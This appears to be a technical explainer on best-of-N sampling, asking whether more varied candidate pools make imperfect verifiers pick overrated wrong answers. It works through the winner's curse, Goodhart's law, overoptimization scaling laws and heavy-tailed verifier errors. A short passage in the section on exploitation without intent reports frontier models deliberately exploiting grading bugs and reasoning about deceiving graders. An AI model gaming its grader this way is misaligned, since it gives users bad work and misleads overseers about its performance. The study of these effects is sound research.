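# Does a more diverse pool of candidates lead to more exploitation of imperfect verifiers?

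## What is candidate diversity, and what counts as exploiting a verifier?

Best-of-N is a simple way to get better answers from an AI model without retraining it. The system generates N candidate answers to one task, a verifier scores each one, and the system submits the highest-scoring one. The verifier can be a set of software tests, another AI model, or anything else that rates answers automatically. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) describes the method as widely used.

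Verifiers make mistakes, though. When one gives a wrong answer a high score, best-of-N will tend to pick that answer because it selects by score alone. Developers often try to make the candidates more varied, hoping that at least one will be right. But a more varied pool may also contain more kinds of wrong answer, some of which may get higher scores than they deserve. How much this matters is partly an empirical question and partly a matter of definition, because researchers use "diversity" to mean several things and measure the harm in several ways.

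### One task, eight programs

HumanEval is a collection of short programming problems with tests. One problem asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows a program by the model CodeGen-6B that does this but also converts every number to an integer, so 2.5 becomes 2. The program passes the standard tests, which contain only whole numbers, but fails a longer test suite that includes decimals.

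Suppose a system draws eight programs for this problem and uses the standard tests as its verifier. Three programs are correct and pass. Four have obvious faults, such as keeping the negative numbers, and fail. One has the integer bug but still passes. The four passing programs tie for the best score, so the system picks one of them at random and has a one in four chance of submitting the program with the integer bug.

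The proxy score is the score the verifier gives a candidate, which here is the test result. True quality is how well the candidate does what the user wants, which here includes handling decimals correctly. Exploitation means the system selects a candidate because the verifier overrates it, as when the program with the integer bug wins the draw. A blind spot is a kind of wrong candidate that the verifier regularly scores highly.

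Coverage is the chance that at least one candidate in the pool is correct. If each draw is correct with probability 3/8, independently of the others, eight draws have a coverage of 1 − (5/8)^8, or about 98%. Coverage doesn't measure whether a correct candidate is then selected. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) treated finding a correct answer and recognising it as separate problems, and measured the gap between them. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the coverage of the model Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. Over the same range, the largest gain from any of their methods for choosing the final answer was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

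### What verifiers get wrong

*Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) sorts verifiers by how they work. Rule-based verifiers apply fixed checks, and may treat "2 hours" and "120 minutes" as different answers. Reward models are neural networks that score either the final answer (outcome reward models) or each step of the reasoning (process reward models). Judge models are language models that assess a candidate in words. Symbolic verifiers translate the reasoning into logic or code and check the translation. Stroebl and colleagues note that proof checkers are a special case, because any proof that passes one is certain to be correct.

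Some verifiers, such as most unit tests, only accept or reject, so the system needs another way to choose among the accepted candidates. Others give graded scores, and the system picks the candidate with the highest score. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analyses both arrangements. With graded scores, the chosen candidate comes from the upper tail of the score distribution, so the verifier's accuracy there matters far more than its average accuracy.

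For a verifier that accepts or rejects candidates, the true positive rate is the chance that it accepts a correct candidate, and the false positive rate is the chance that it accepts a wrong one. In the example, these rates are 3 out of 3 and 1 out of 5. Real test suites can reject correct candidates and accept wrong ones. Brown and colleagues ran the tests in CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, on solutions that the dataset lists as correct. Some of these solutions failed in 35 of 122 problems. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) uses verifiers with a range of false positive rates. The weakest accepts every program, three artificial ones reject roughly 25%, 50% and 75% of the wrong programs, and the strongest combines public and private tests.

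The wrong share among accepted candidates, which is 1 out of 4 in the example, is different from the false positive rate, though papers often mix the two up. It depends on the pool as well as on the verifier. Stroebl and colleagues use a simple model of Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval in which the tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones, so the false positive rate is always 25%. On easy problems, where 87% of the model's programs are correct, wrong programs make up about 4% of those that pass. On hard problems, where only 13% are correct, they make up about 63%. Elsewhere in the same paper, "false positive rate" means the wrong share among accepted candidates. So if a change in prompts lowers the proportion of correct candidates, the wrong share goes up even though the verifier is as good as before.

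Using more verifiers does not necessarily remove a blind spot. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500, a subset of the MATH problems, got past at least six of eight judge models.

### Three things that go by the name of diversity

The easiest way to get a more varied pool is to draw more candidates from the same model with the same prompt. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and picks each token at random according to a set of probabilities. The sampling temperature T controls how even these probabilities are. A token with a raw score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T). When T is close to zero, the model almost always writes the most likely token, and higher temperatures give unlikely tokens more of a chance. Brown and colleagues used a positive temperature as their only source of variety and kept the prompt and settings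 the same for up to 10,000 samples. Increasing only N, from eight draws to eighty, will turn up rarer programs, but each draw is as likely to have the integer bug as before.

A system can also widen the distribution it samples from, without increasing N, by raising the temperature, varying the prompt or using several models. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried all three in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*. In one comparison, GPT-4o-mini wrote 100 solutions for each problem in MBPP, a set of simple programming tasks. Varying the problem-solving instructions in the prompt lowered the similarity of the solutions, on a measure of shared vocabulary, from 0.215 to 0.163, and raised the share of problems with at least one correct solution from 82.1% to 89.9%. Adding nonsense verse to the prompt neither lowered similarity nor raised that share. Wang and colleagues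 call their setting best-of-N, but they mostly measure coverage, which counts a problem as solved if any candidate is correct. Their main results therefore show that a more diverse pool is more likely to contain a correct answer, but not whether an imperfect verifier would pick it.

A pool can also contain more distinct approaches to the problem. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) say that two solutions to a mathematics problem take different approaches if they differ meaningfully in technique, setup or point of view (coordinates instead of classical geometry, for example). Differences in wording and notation do not count. They asked people to label 80 pairs of correct solutions by this definition and compared the labels with two standard measures of textual difference. Light rewording was enough to make two solutions with the same approach score as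 more different than two solutions with different approaches. A pool may therefore score as very diverse on these measures even if all its solutions take the same approach.

The same distinction applies to the positive-numbers task. Renaming a program's variables changes its text but not its behavior, so if it had the integer bug before, it still does. Sorting the list and cutting it at zero is a different approach from checking the items one by one. Unit tests check only what a program does, so new names cannot change their result, but a judge model reads the text, and its verdict may well depend on the wording too. Lee and colleagues apply the definition only to correct solutions. Exploitation involves wrong solutions, so the useful question there is whether the candidates go wrong in different ways.

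The question of whether variety leads to more exploitation concerns wider distributions and distinct approaches. Even at a fixed N, both can change how likely each candidate is to be correct and how likely it is to fall into a verifier's blind spot. An experiment that adds variety by adding candidates mixes this effect with the effect of a larger N.

### Four ways to count exploitation

The loosest measure of exploitation is the chance that the pool contains a wrong candidate that the verifier overrates. A stricter measure is the chance that the system selects such a candidate. Under both measures, exploitation either happens or does not.

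With graded scores, the winner's proxy score can exceed its true quality even when the user has lost nothing. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this gap to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's worth. Suppose eight candidates all have a true quality of 50, and the verifier's errors are independent and bell-shaped, with an error spread of 10. (The error spread is the standard deviation of proxy score minus true quality across the candidates for one task.) The winner will score about 64 on average, 14 points above its true quality, but the user has lost nothing because no other candidate in the pool was better.

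The fourth measure is how much lower the winner's true quality is than that of the winner from a narrower pool. Khalaf and colleagues study a related loss, overoptimization, in which selecting too hard on the proxy score lowers true quality. They vary the strength of selection, for instance by changing N. Isolating the effect of diversity requires comparing a narrow and a wide pool of the same size.

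Three invented pools for the positive-numbers task show how the measures can differ. Each pool has eight independent draws. Correct programs and programs with the integer bug always pass the tests, and all others fail. The system submits a random program from those that pass, or nothing if none do. Iyengar gives the chance that it submits a correct program as (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N), where N is the number of draws, a is the chance that a single draw is correct and passes, and s is the chance that a single draw passes. The second factor is the chance that at least one draw passes, and a/s is the chance that a passing program is correct. As N grows, the result approaches a/s, the precision ceiling.

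| | Narrow pool | Wider pool A | Wider pool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that one draw is correct | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Chance that one draw has the integer bug | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Coverage | 57% | 94% | 57% |
| Pool contains the bug | 8% | 34% | 57% |
| System submits the bug | 6% | 14% | 42% |
| Average gap for a submitted program (pass = 1, correct = 1) | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| System submits a correct program | 55% | 83% | 42% |

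The bug is present and selected more often in pool A than in the narrow pool, and the gap is larger. The system also submits a correct program 83% of the time with pool A, compared with 55% with the narrow pool. A researcher who counts bugs would report that variety increased exploitation, while one who counts correct submissions would report a large improvement, and both would be correct. Pool B is worse than the narrow pool on all four measures, although the two pools have the same coverage.

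Even the comparison between the narrow pool and pool A depends on how bad a wrong answer is. The last row treats a buggy program as no worse than no program. Stroebl and colleagues also consider cases where it is worse, since a bug that passes the tests may end up in working software. If a correct program scores 1 and a buggy one scores -4, the narrow pool averages 0.33 and pool A averages 0.28. The narrow pool overtakes pool A once the penalty for a buggy program exceeds about 3.3 times the value of a correct one.

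### Exploitation without intent

The model doesn't have to aim at a high score in any of these examples. It writes its eight programs without seeing the tests, and the integer bug is an ordinary mistake. In the narrow pool, selection raises the share of programs with the bug from one in a hundred drafts to one in eleven submissions, without any change to the model.

Researchers also use the term "reward hacking" for cases where a model deliberately tries to fool its grader. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, describes systems that exploited bugs in the scoring code while showing awareness that users did not want this. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) contrasts early systems, which found high-scoring behaviour more or less by accident, with recent models that reason explicitly about how to deceive a grader. Such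 a model can cheat in a single attempt, whereas exploitation by selection requires at least two candidates.

The two can occur together. If one draft in a hundred contains a deliberate trick that passes the tests, best-of-N will select it as often as it selects the integer bug, and the user gets a bad program either way. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly holds that the validity of an AI evaluation depends on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model intended. The model's intent is also hard to establish. When UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, asked models about their attempts to cheat, they often described their actions as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules.

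## How does exploitation grow with the number of candidates?

Increasing the number of candidates, N, with the same model, prompt and temperature provides the baseline for judging the effect of diversity. As N grows, the winner's true quality usually rises at first, and so does the amount by which its proxy score overstates that quality. Whether true quality later falls depends mostly on which candidates the verifier ranks highest.

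### The winner's curse

The winner's curse grows with the number of competitors. In the earlier example of eight equally good candidates, it added about 14 points to the winner's score. Thaler (1988) explained that each extra bidder in an auction makes it more likely that the winner has overestimated the item's value. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, extended the idea to any decision in which someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. On average, the chosen option is worth less than its estimate, even when the estimates are unbiased. In their simplest example, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are equally good, and the highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error.

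The verifier's average overestimate of the top-scoring candidate grows with the number of candidates, but at a slowing rate. If the candidates are equally good and the verifier's errors are normally distributed, the overestimate averages 1.0 standard deviations of the error with four candidates, 1.8 with 16, 2.3 with 64 and 3.2 with 1,000.

Candidates usually differ in true quality too, so selection also brings a real benefit. Suppose the true quality of the eight candidates varies with a standard deviation of 10, the same as the error spread, and independently of the errors. The winner then scores about 20 points above the average candidate, of which about 10 are real and 10 are error. The overestimate is smaller than the earlier 14 points because real differences now partly decide which candidate wins. Smith and Winkler (2007) found the same pattern when they corrected their original simulations: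 the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move apart. With 1,000 candidates, the winner scores about 46 points above average, of which about 23 are real, so both the verifier's overestimate and the user's benefit more than double.

### When more selection makes answers worse

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people use it as a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates several mechanisms behind it, two of which require only selection. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy score is true quality plus noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for noise, as in the winner's curse. In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches cases so unusual that the normal relationship between score and quality breaks down. This can happen because the verifier learned a simplified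 rule from ordinary cases, or because the relationship is different at the extremes. One example in the paper is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes a version of this for language models. If longer answers were always better in a reward model's training data, the model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well past the point where extra length helps.

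The two mechanisms have different consequences for N. Gao and colleagues show that if quality and noise are independent and both bell-shaped, the expected true gain is a fixed fraction of the gain in score:

variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of noise)

In the example above, this fraction is one half. In that case, a larger N never lowers expected quality, however large the overestimate becomes. A decline requires another cause, such as an extremal failure or noise of a different shape. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that, for noise, the result depends on how often very large errors occur.

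### The scaling law of 2022

Human ratings of enough answers to measure this decline would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues replaced human raters with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as true quality. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. A language model then wrote N answers to each prompt, a proxy picked one, and the gold model scored the pick.

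They plotted the results against the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of selected answers has moved from the distribution of the model's single drafts. For best-of-N they used the formula

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats (the unit of KL when the logarithm is natural). It is 0 for N = 1, about 5.9 for N = 1,000 and about 10 for N = 60,000. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the average gain in gold score follows

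R = d(a − b·d)

The coefficient a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b sets how fast that improvement slows. Quality peaks at d = a/(2b) and then falls. Gao and colleagues chose this form from data up to N = 1,000 and then ran an experiment up to N = 60,000, where its predictions held.

Both coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, and b was smaller for larger proxies. Gao and colleagues attribute b mainly to extremal Goodhart, so they interpret its decrease as a sign that larger proxies are harder to exploit. Training proxies on more comparisons also gave better answers and less overoptimization, though a and b changed less regularly with the amount of data than with proxy size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance.

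One of their experiments changed the answer-writing model rather than the proxy. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, because its answers were better to begin with. Yet for both models, gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. So changing the source of the candidates does not necessarily change the amount of exploitation. But the experiment compared only two sizes of model and did not measure how varied their answers were.

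The law describes averages over many prompts, and single prompts can look very different. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer that a small proxy scored highest out of 10 was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The highest out of 100 was about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34, and it still won at N = 1,000. At N = 30,000 the winner was about a pothole. Its gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's, which suggests that the gold model also makes mistakes. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

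*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) revisited the effect of training data with newer models. It used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and tried values of N up to 8,192. A proxy's highest true gain grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. √(log M) rises by only 40% when M goes from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, a fit to log M was nearly as good (R² of 0.990 against 0.992), so the exact form of the growth is less certain than its slowness. The paper's theory also implies that the KL divergence should grow in line with log M. Since KL is close to ln N − 1 for large N, a developer with ten times as much relevant data could use about ten times as many candidates.

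### Does quality always fall in the end?

Khalaf and colleagues call one of their theorems the "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but the decline in true quality is inevitable only under certain conditions. Every answer that a model might write can be ranked by its proxy score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. A single draft is equally likely to fall anywhere in this ranking. Best-of-N picks the highest-scoring of N drafts, whose rank u has probability density N·u^(N−1). As N grows, this density gradually concentrates near 1, so the user gets whatever true quality the top-ranked answers have.

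Khalaf and colleagues derive four possible patterns for average quality as the number of candidates, N, grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Quality rises and then falls, as in Gao and colleagues' curves, when higher-ranked answers are better near the bottom of the verifier's ranking but worse near the top. If the answers the verifier scores highest are the best ones, quality eventually rises with N, but mistakes lower in the ranking can make it fall first.

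In their first experiment, they deliberately built in such a fault. They generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and set the proxy score equal to true quality everywhere except among the top-scoring answers, where they reversed the relationship. As N grew, average quality rose and then fell. They found the same pattern in some runs with small reward models trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. In some of the runs, a quarter of the labels were wrong.

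The theorem also states that average quality can change direction at most once, whatever the true quality of the answers. This needs a further condition, namely that true quality itself changes direction at most once along the ranking. Suppose that the bottom half of the ranking is wrong, the next 40% is right, the next 9.9% is wrong and the top 0.1% is right. The chance that best-of-N submits a right answer is then

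0.9^N − 0.5^N + 1 − 0.999^N

This is 40% for a single draft, 61% for N = 3, 5% for N = 50 and 63% for N = 1,000. A developer who tested N only up to 50 would see the drop to 5% but not the later rise.

### A robot with 75 candidate actions

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested best-of-N on simulated robots. A robot control model proposed N short sequences of movements, and a physics simulator predicted what each would do. The verifier scored the predictions for safety and progress, the robot carried out the highest-scoring sequence, and the process repeated. The researchers gave the verifier one of three faults: random errors of about 10 centimeters in the predicted positions of objects, a simulated arm that responded too weakly, or one that responded too strongly. These faults affected only the verifier's predictions, so the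 researchers could check each choice in an accurate simulation. They ran each of 60 tasks ten times.

| | One candidate | 75 candidates, imperfect verifiers | 75 candidates, perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed safely | 43.8% | 47.0% | 49.8% |
| Safety violation | 10.3% | 9.1% | 4.5% |

More candidates helped on average, even with the faulty verifiers. The faulty verifiers achieved about half of a perfect verifier's improvement in safe completion, but only about a fifth of its reduction in violations.

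In some tasks, though, results got worse as N grew. In the most difficult tasks near simulated people, with the arm that responded too strongly, safe completion fell from 82% to 70% between N = 30 and N = 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. When the researchers increased the runs per task to 18, safe completion still fell, from 77% to 64%. In a task that involved placing a banana, violations rose from 40% to 80% between N = 5 and N = 50, but with only ten runs at each N. Khattar and colleagues picked these examples after seeing the results, so they show that reversals can happen but not how common they are. In the tasks near people, the winner's proxy score also fell between N = 30 and N = 75, so the drop in safe completion may not be due to exploitation.

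A more direct test used saved decisions from 40 of the tasks. For each decision, the researchers removed every candidate that the faulty verifier predicted to be unsafe and took the one with the best progress score from the rest. When they used all 75 saved candidates instead of five, the number of decisions that led to an unsafe action rose from 95 to 161. The verifier had predicted that every one of these actions was safe, so a stricter filter on its predictions would not have caught them. Part of the increase may come from 268 difficult decisions that did not count with five candidates, because the verifier predicted that all five were unsafe. With 75 candidates, it always predicted that at least one was safe.

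### Two pools of sixteen

All of these studies keep the source of the candidates fixed while N grows. Their curves can't show the effect of diversity, because the KL divergence depends only on N, not on what the answers are, how much they differ or how good they are. It is the average, over winners, of the logarithm of the density N·u^(N−1), which equals ln N plus (N − 1) times the average of ln u. Among winners, the average of ln u is −1/N, so the KL divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N.

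If a developer draws 16 answers at a low temperature and another 16 at a high temperature, the divergence is 1.84 nats for both pools. It is measured from the distribution that the candidates were drawn from, and raising the temperature changes that distribution.

The formula assumes that no two answers tie. Beirami and colleagues proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) that in general it gives only an upper bound. Suppose a model has two possible answers and writes each half of the time. Best-of-16 almost always returns the one with the higher score, so the true divergence is about ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 1.84. Extreme repetition therefore lowers the exact divergence but not the value given by the formula, which Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues both use.

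In Gao and colleagues' law, diversity can therefore change the curve only through a and b. It can also change the average quality of a single draft, but the law sets that to zero for every model. As an invented example, suppose a narrow pool has a = 1.0 and b = 0.2, a wider one has a = 1.3 and b = 0.4, and single drafts are equally good in both. At N = 16, the wider pool gains 1.03 and the narrow one 0.99. The two are level at about N = 25. At N = 1,000, the wider pool gains only 0.80 and the narrow one 1.25. An experiment at a single value of N could thus find that variety helps or that it hurts, depending on the value.

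Aouad and colleagues prove a bound that hints at how a might change. The gain in true quality is at most σ√(2K), where K is the KL divergence and σ is the standard deviation of true quality among the answers. If a wider pool doubles σ, the bound doubles at the same N. But the bound doesn't include the spread of the verifier's errors, which a wider pool may also increase.

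## When does a wider spread of candidates favour the verifier's mistakes?

A wider pool can have more variation in the candidates' true quality, in the verifier's errors, or in both. Variation in quality helps the verifier pick a better candidate, but variation in its errors makes it more likely to pick an overrated one. As long as the errors are unrelated to quality, best-of-N cannot do worse on average than a random pick from the same pool, because a better candidate always has at least as good a chance of winning as a worse one. It can do worse only if the errors depend on quality, for instance if they vary more among wrong answers than among correct ones.

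### Two spreads in one score

A candidate's proxy score is S = V + E, where V is its true quality and E is the verifier's error. Suppose V and E are independent and both bell-shaped across the candidates for one task. Only differences between candidates affect which one is selected, so a judge model that gives every answer to a task ten points too many still picks the same winner.

The standard deviation of the score is sd(S) = √(var(V) + var(E)). On average, the highest of N scores lies m_N × sd(S) above the pool's average, where m_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. For N = 16 it is about 1.77. As Gao and colleagues showed, part of the winner's lead is real and the rest is error, in proportion to the two variances:

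true gain = m_N × var(V) / sd(S)

overestimate = m_N × var(E) / sd(S)

Plant and animal breeders use the same result. They choose parents by a measured trait such as yield, which depends partly on genes and partly on soil and weather. According to the breeder's equation, the improvement in the next generation equals the trait's heritability times the selection differential, which is how far the chosen parents' average for the trait exceeds the population's. In best-of-N, the heritability is var(V)/var(S), the selection differential is m_N × sd(S), and their product is the true gain. *Introducing Beneficial Alleles from Plant Genetic Resources into the Wheat Germplasm* (Sharma, Schulthess and colleagues, 2021) gives the equation for wheat as selection intensity times accuracy times the standard deviation of breeding values, divided by the length of the breeding cycle. For best-of-N, the intensity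 is m_N and the accuracy is sd(V)/sd(S), the correlation between score and quality.

The table applies the two formulas to 16 candidates.

| Pool | sd(V) | sd(E) | True gain | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow pool | 1 | 0.5 | 1.58 | 0.39 |
| Quality spread doubles | 2 | 0.5 | 3.43 | 0.21 |
| Error spread doubles | 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Both double | 2 | 1 | 3.16 | 0.79 |
| Quality spread doubles, error spread grows eightfold | 2 | 4 | 1.58 | 6.32 |

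The effect of diversity depends on whether it widens the spread of the candidates' quality or of the verifier's errors. A wider spread of quality more than doubles the gain and shrinks the overestimate, because selection then depends more on real differences between candidates. A wider spread of errors lowers the gain and roughly triples the overestimate.

In this model, though, a growing error spread raises the overestimate well before it lowers the gain. In the last row, the user gets answers exactly as good as those from the narrow pool, although the overestimate is 16 times as large. If a wider pool doubles the quality spread, the error spread has to grow at least fourfold before the gain falls. If the quality spread instead grows by 10% from the narrow pool, the overestimate rises once the error spread grows by more than about 4%, but the gain falls only if the error spread grows by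 more than about 58%. Between those two figures, the winner's score is more inflated and the winner is also better.

### When the wider pool is worse on average

The formulas measure the gain relative to the pool's own average, which widening may lower. Suppose a change of prompt doubles both spreads but lowers average quality by one unit. With 16 candidates, the user still gains 3.16 − 1.58 − 1 = 0.58 units. With four candidates the wider pool is slightly worse, and with only one candidate the user loses one unit. The break-even point is between four and five candidates.

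Breeders face this choice when they cross an elite variety with an old or wild one. Sharma and colleagues describe the Chinese landrace Sumai-3, which resists a fungal disease but has a reputation for poor performance in the field. Many breeders avoided it for that reason, but it has contributed to more than 20 wheat lines in North America, where the disease is more severe.

Schnell and Utz introduced a "usefulness criterion" for comparing crosses in 1975, according to *Optimization of crossing strategy based on the usefulness criterion in interpopulation crosses*. It estimates the quality of a cross's best offspring by adding the expected gain from selection to the cross's average. *Why usefulness is rarely useful* (Wang, Feldmann and Runcie, 2024) found that choosing crosses this way worked better than choosing them by predicted average alone only when heritability was high, selection was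 strong and few genes affected the trait, and even then the advantage was small. In best-of-N, high heritability corresponds to an accurate verifier and strong selection to a large N, so variety that lowers average quality is most likely to help under those two conditions.

### Errors with heavy tails

The model depends on very large errors being extremely rare, as they are when errors are bell-shaped. Suppose a candidate scores 10. It might have a quality of 1 and an error of 9, or a quality of 0 and an error of 10. The more likely an error of 9 is relative to an error of 10, the stronger the evidence that the candidate's quality is 1 rather than 0.

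| Distribution of errors | Error of 9 compared with 10 | Error of 99 compared with 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 13,000 times as likely | about 10^43 times as likely |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 2.7 times as likely | 2.7 times as likely |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 1.5 times as likely | 1.04 times as likely |

When the verifier's errors are normally distributed, the higher the score, the stronger the evidence of quality. With Laplace errors, the evidence eventually stops getting stronger as the score rises. With heavy-tailed errors, such as those from a Student's t distribution, extreme values are much more common, so an extremely high score is almost no evidence of quality.

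Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove this for best-of-N, assuming that quality has an upper limit and that errors are independent of it. As N grows, the winner's expected quality approaches the best possible level under normal errors and levels off above the average under Laplace errors. Under heavy-tailed errors, it eventually falls back to that of a random candidate. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, also assume independent errors and prove a similar contrast for accepting every candidate that scores above a rising threshold. Heavy-tailed errors bring the average quality of accepted candidates back to that of the whole pool, if quality has a sufficiently lighter tail. If the errors have light enough tails and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of accepted candidates rises without limit.

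Quality may not fall until the pool is large. Gui and colleagues simulated pools of up to 512 candidates. When errors followed a t distribution with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, quality rose and then fell. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at 512 candidates, although the theorem predicts an eventual fall. When score and quality were more strongly correlated, the fall was smaller and began at a larger pool size.

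Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy-tailed errors in two real reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. They measured scores rather than errors, arguing that light-tailed scores usually imply light-tailed errors. Starling's scores were close to normal for 16,000 texts by the model Llama 7B-chat, but harder to classify for random strings of tokens. The researchers also searched for strings that Starling overrates. The most overrated string they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's texts, but the chance of Llama writing it was about one in 10^580, so best-of-N would never find it. They leave open whether a stronger search would find worse cases.

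Errors with such light tails do not produce a decline if they are independent of quality, so they do not explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured in 2022. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors in those experiments depended on quality.

### Errors that depend on quality

Suppose one kind of candidate has a quality of 1 and the verifier's errors in scoring it have a standard deviation of 1, while another kind has a quality of 0 and errors with a standard deviation of 2. The better kind scores above 1 half of the time, and the worse kind 31% of the time. But the worse kind is about 200 times as likely to score above 5. The better kind therefore usually gets the top score when there are few candidates, but as more are added, the top score rises until only the worse kind is likely to reach it.

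If a verifier's errors are normally distributed but their spread depends on candidate quality, the winner's quality approaches whatever level has the largest error spread as N grows. Gui and colleagues call this "scale beats shift". If that level is below the pool's average, best-of-N with a large N does worse on average than a random pick. They simulated candidates with a mean quality of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and gave worse candidates larger errors. In the worst case, the winner's quality had fallen 1.94 from its peak by N = 512 and was below the pool's average. In one setting where quality fell, the verifier had a rank accuracy of 0.83, which would look respectable on an ordinary benchmark.

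When a verifier's errors depend on quality, they can also limit the benefit of selection without making it harmful. In an example by Kwa and colleagues, true quality follows a standard normal distribution. The verifier scores most candidates perfectly, but it makes normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 on those within one standard deviation of the average. Almost all very high scores then belong to these middling candidates. Kwa and colleagues say the selected quality approaches 0, the pool's average. Gui and colleagues' theorem implies that it approaches 1, because normal errors still favour the best of the middling candidates. Either way, the selected quality levels off when it would otherwise rise without limit.

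Light-tailed errors do not always prevent harm from over-optimization when errors and quality are related. El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimizing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful, and they tie the strong form to heavy tails. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) drops the assumption that errors are independent of quality and finds the strong form with light-tailed errors too. In its setting, lighter tails make the harm begin sooner.

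### The best correct answer against the best wrong one

For tasks where answers are either right or wrong, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, describe best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. They assume that the answers to a problem are independent draws from one model, and that correct and wrong answers each have their own continuous distribution of scores.

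If the scores of a group, either the correct answers or the wrong ones, are bell-shaped with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the highest of n scores is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n). The mean stays fixed while the other term grows with n, so the group with the larger standard deviation eventually has the highest score. The means matter more when n is small. Going from one candidate to two raises accuracy if a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time, which for bell-shaped scores means that correct answers have the higher mean. Yano and colleagues combine the two comparisons, of means and of standard deviations, into four phases.

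| Higher mean score | Larger spread of scores | Accuracy as N grows |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Correct answers | Rises towards 100% |
| Wrong answers | Correct answers | Falls at first, then rises towards 100% |
| Correct answers | Wrong answers | Rises at first, then falls towards 0% |
| Wrong answers | Wrong answers | Falls towards 0% |

Even in the phases where the success rate approaches 100%, the chance of failure shrinks more slowly with an imperfect verifier (roughly as a power of N) than with a perfect one (exponentially).

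The third row is the case that Yano and colleagues call reward hacking. They estimate the number of candidates at which the highest wrong score catches up with the highest correct one as

n* = exp( gap² / (2 (sd_wrong − sd_correct)²) )

where the gap is the difference between the two means. With a gap of 1 and sd_correct = 1, n* is about 3,000 if sd_wrong is 1.25, but only about 7 if sd_wrong is 1.5. Because of the exponential, a modest change in the spread of wrong answers' scores can move the crossover from far outside a developer's budget to well inside it.

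The crossover is not the best value of N. The table shows the accuracy for these two cases, calculated directly from the bell curves, assuming half the drafts are correct.

| | sd_wrong = 1.25 | sd_wrong = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| n* | about 3,000 | about 7 |
| Highest accuracy | 74%, near N = 30 | 65%, near N = 5 |
| Accuracy at N = 30 | 74% | 56% |
| Accuracy at a large N | 63% at N = 3,000 | 21% at N = 1,000 |

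Yano and colleagues report that n* agreed well with the best N in their simulations. The two agree in the right-hand column, but in the left-hand column accuracy peaks at about a hundredth of n*, though accuracy at n* is still well above the 50% of a single draft. The formula therefore gives a rough idea of when wrong answers take over, but a developer who used it to set N could go far past the peak.

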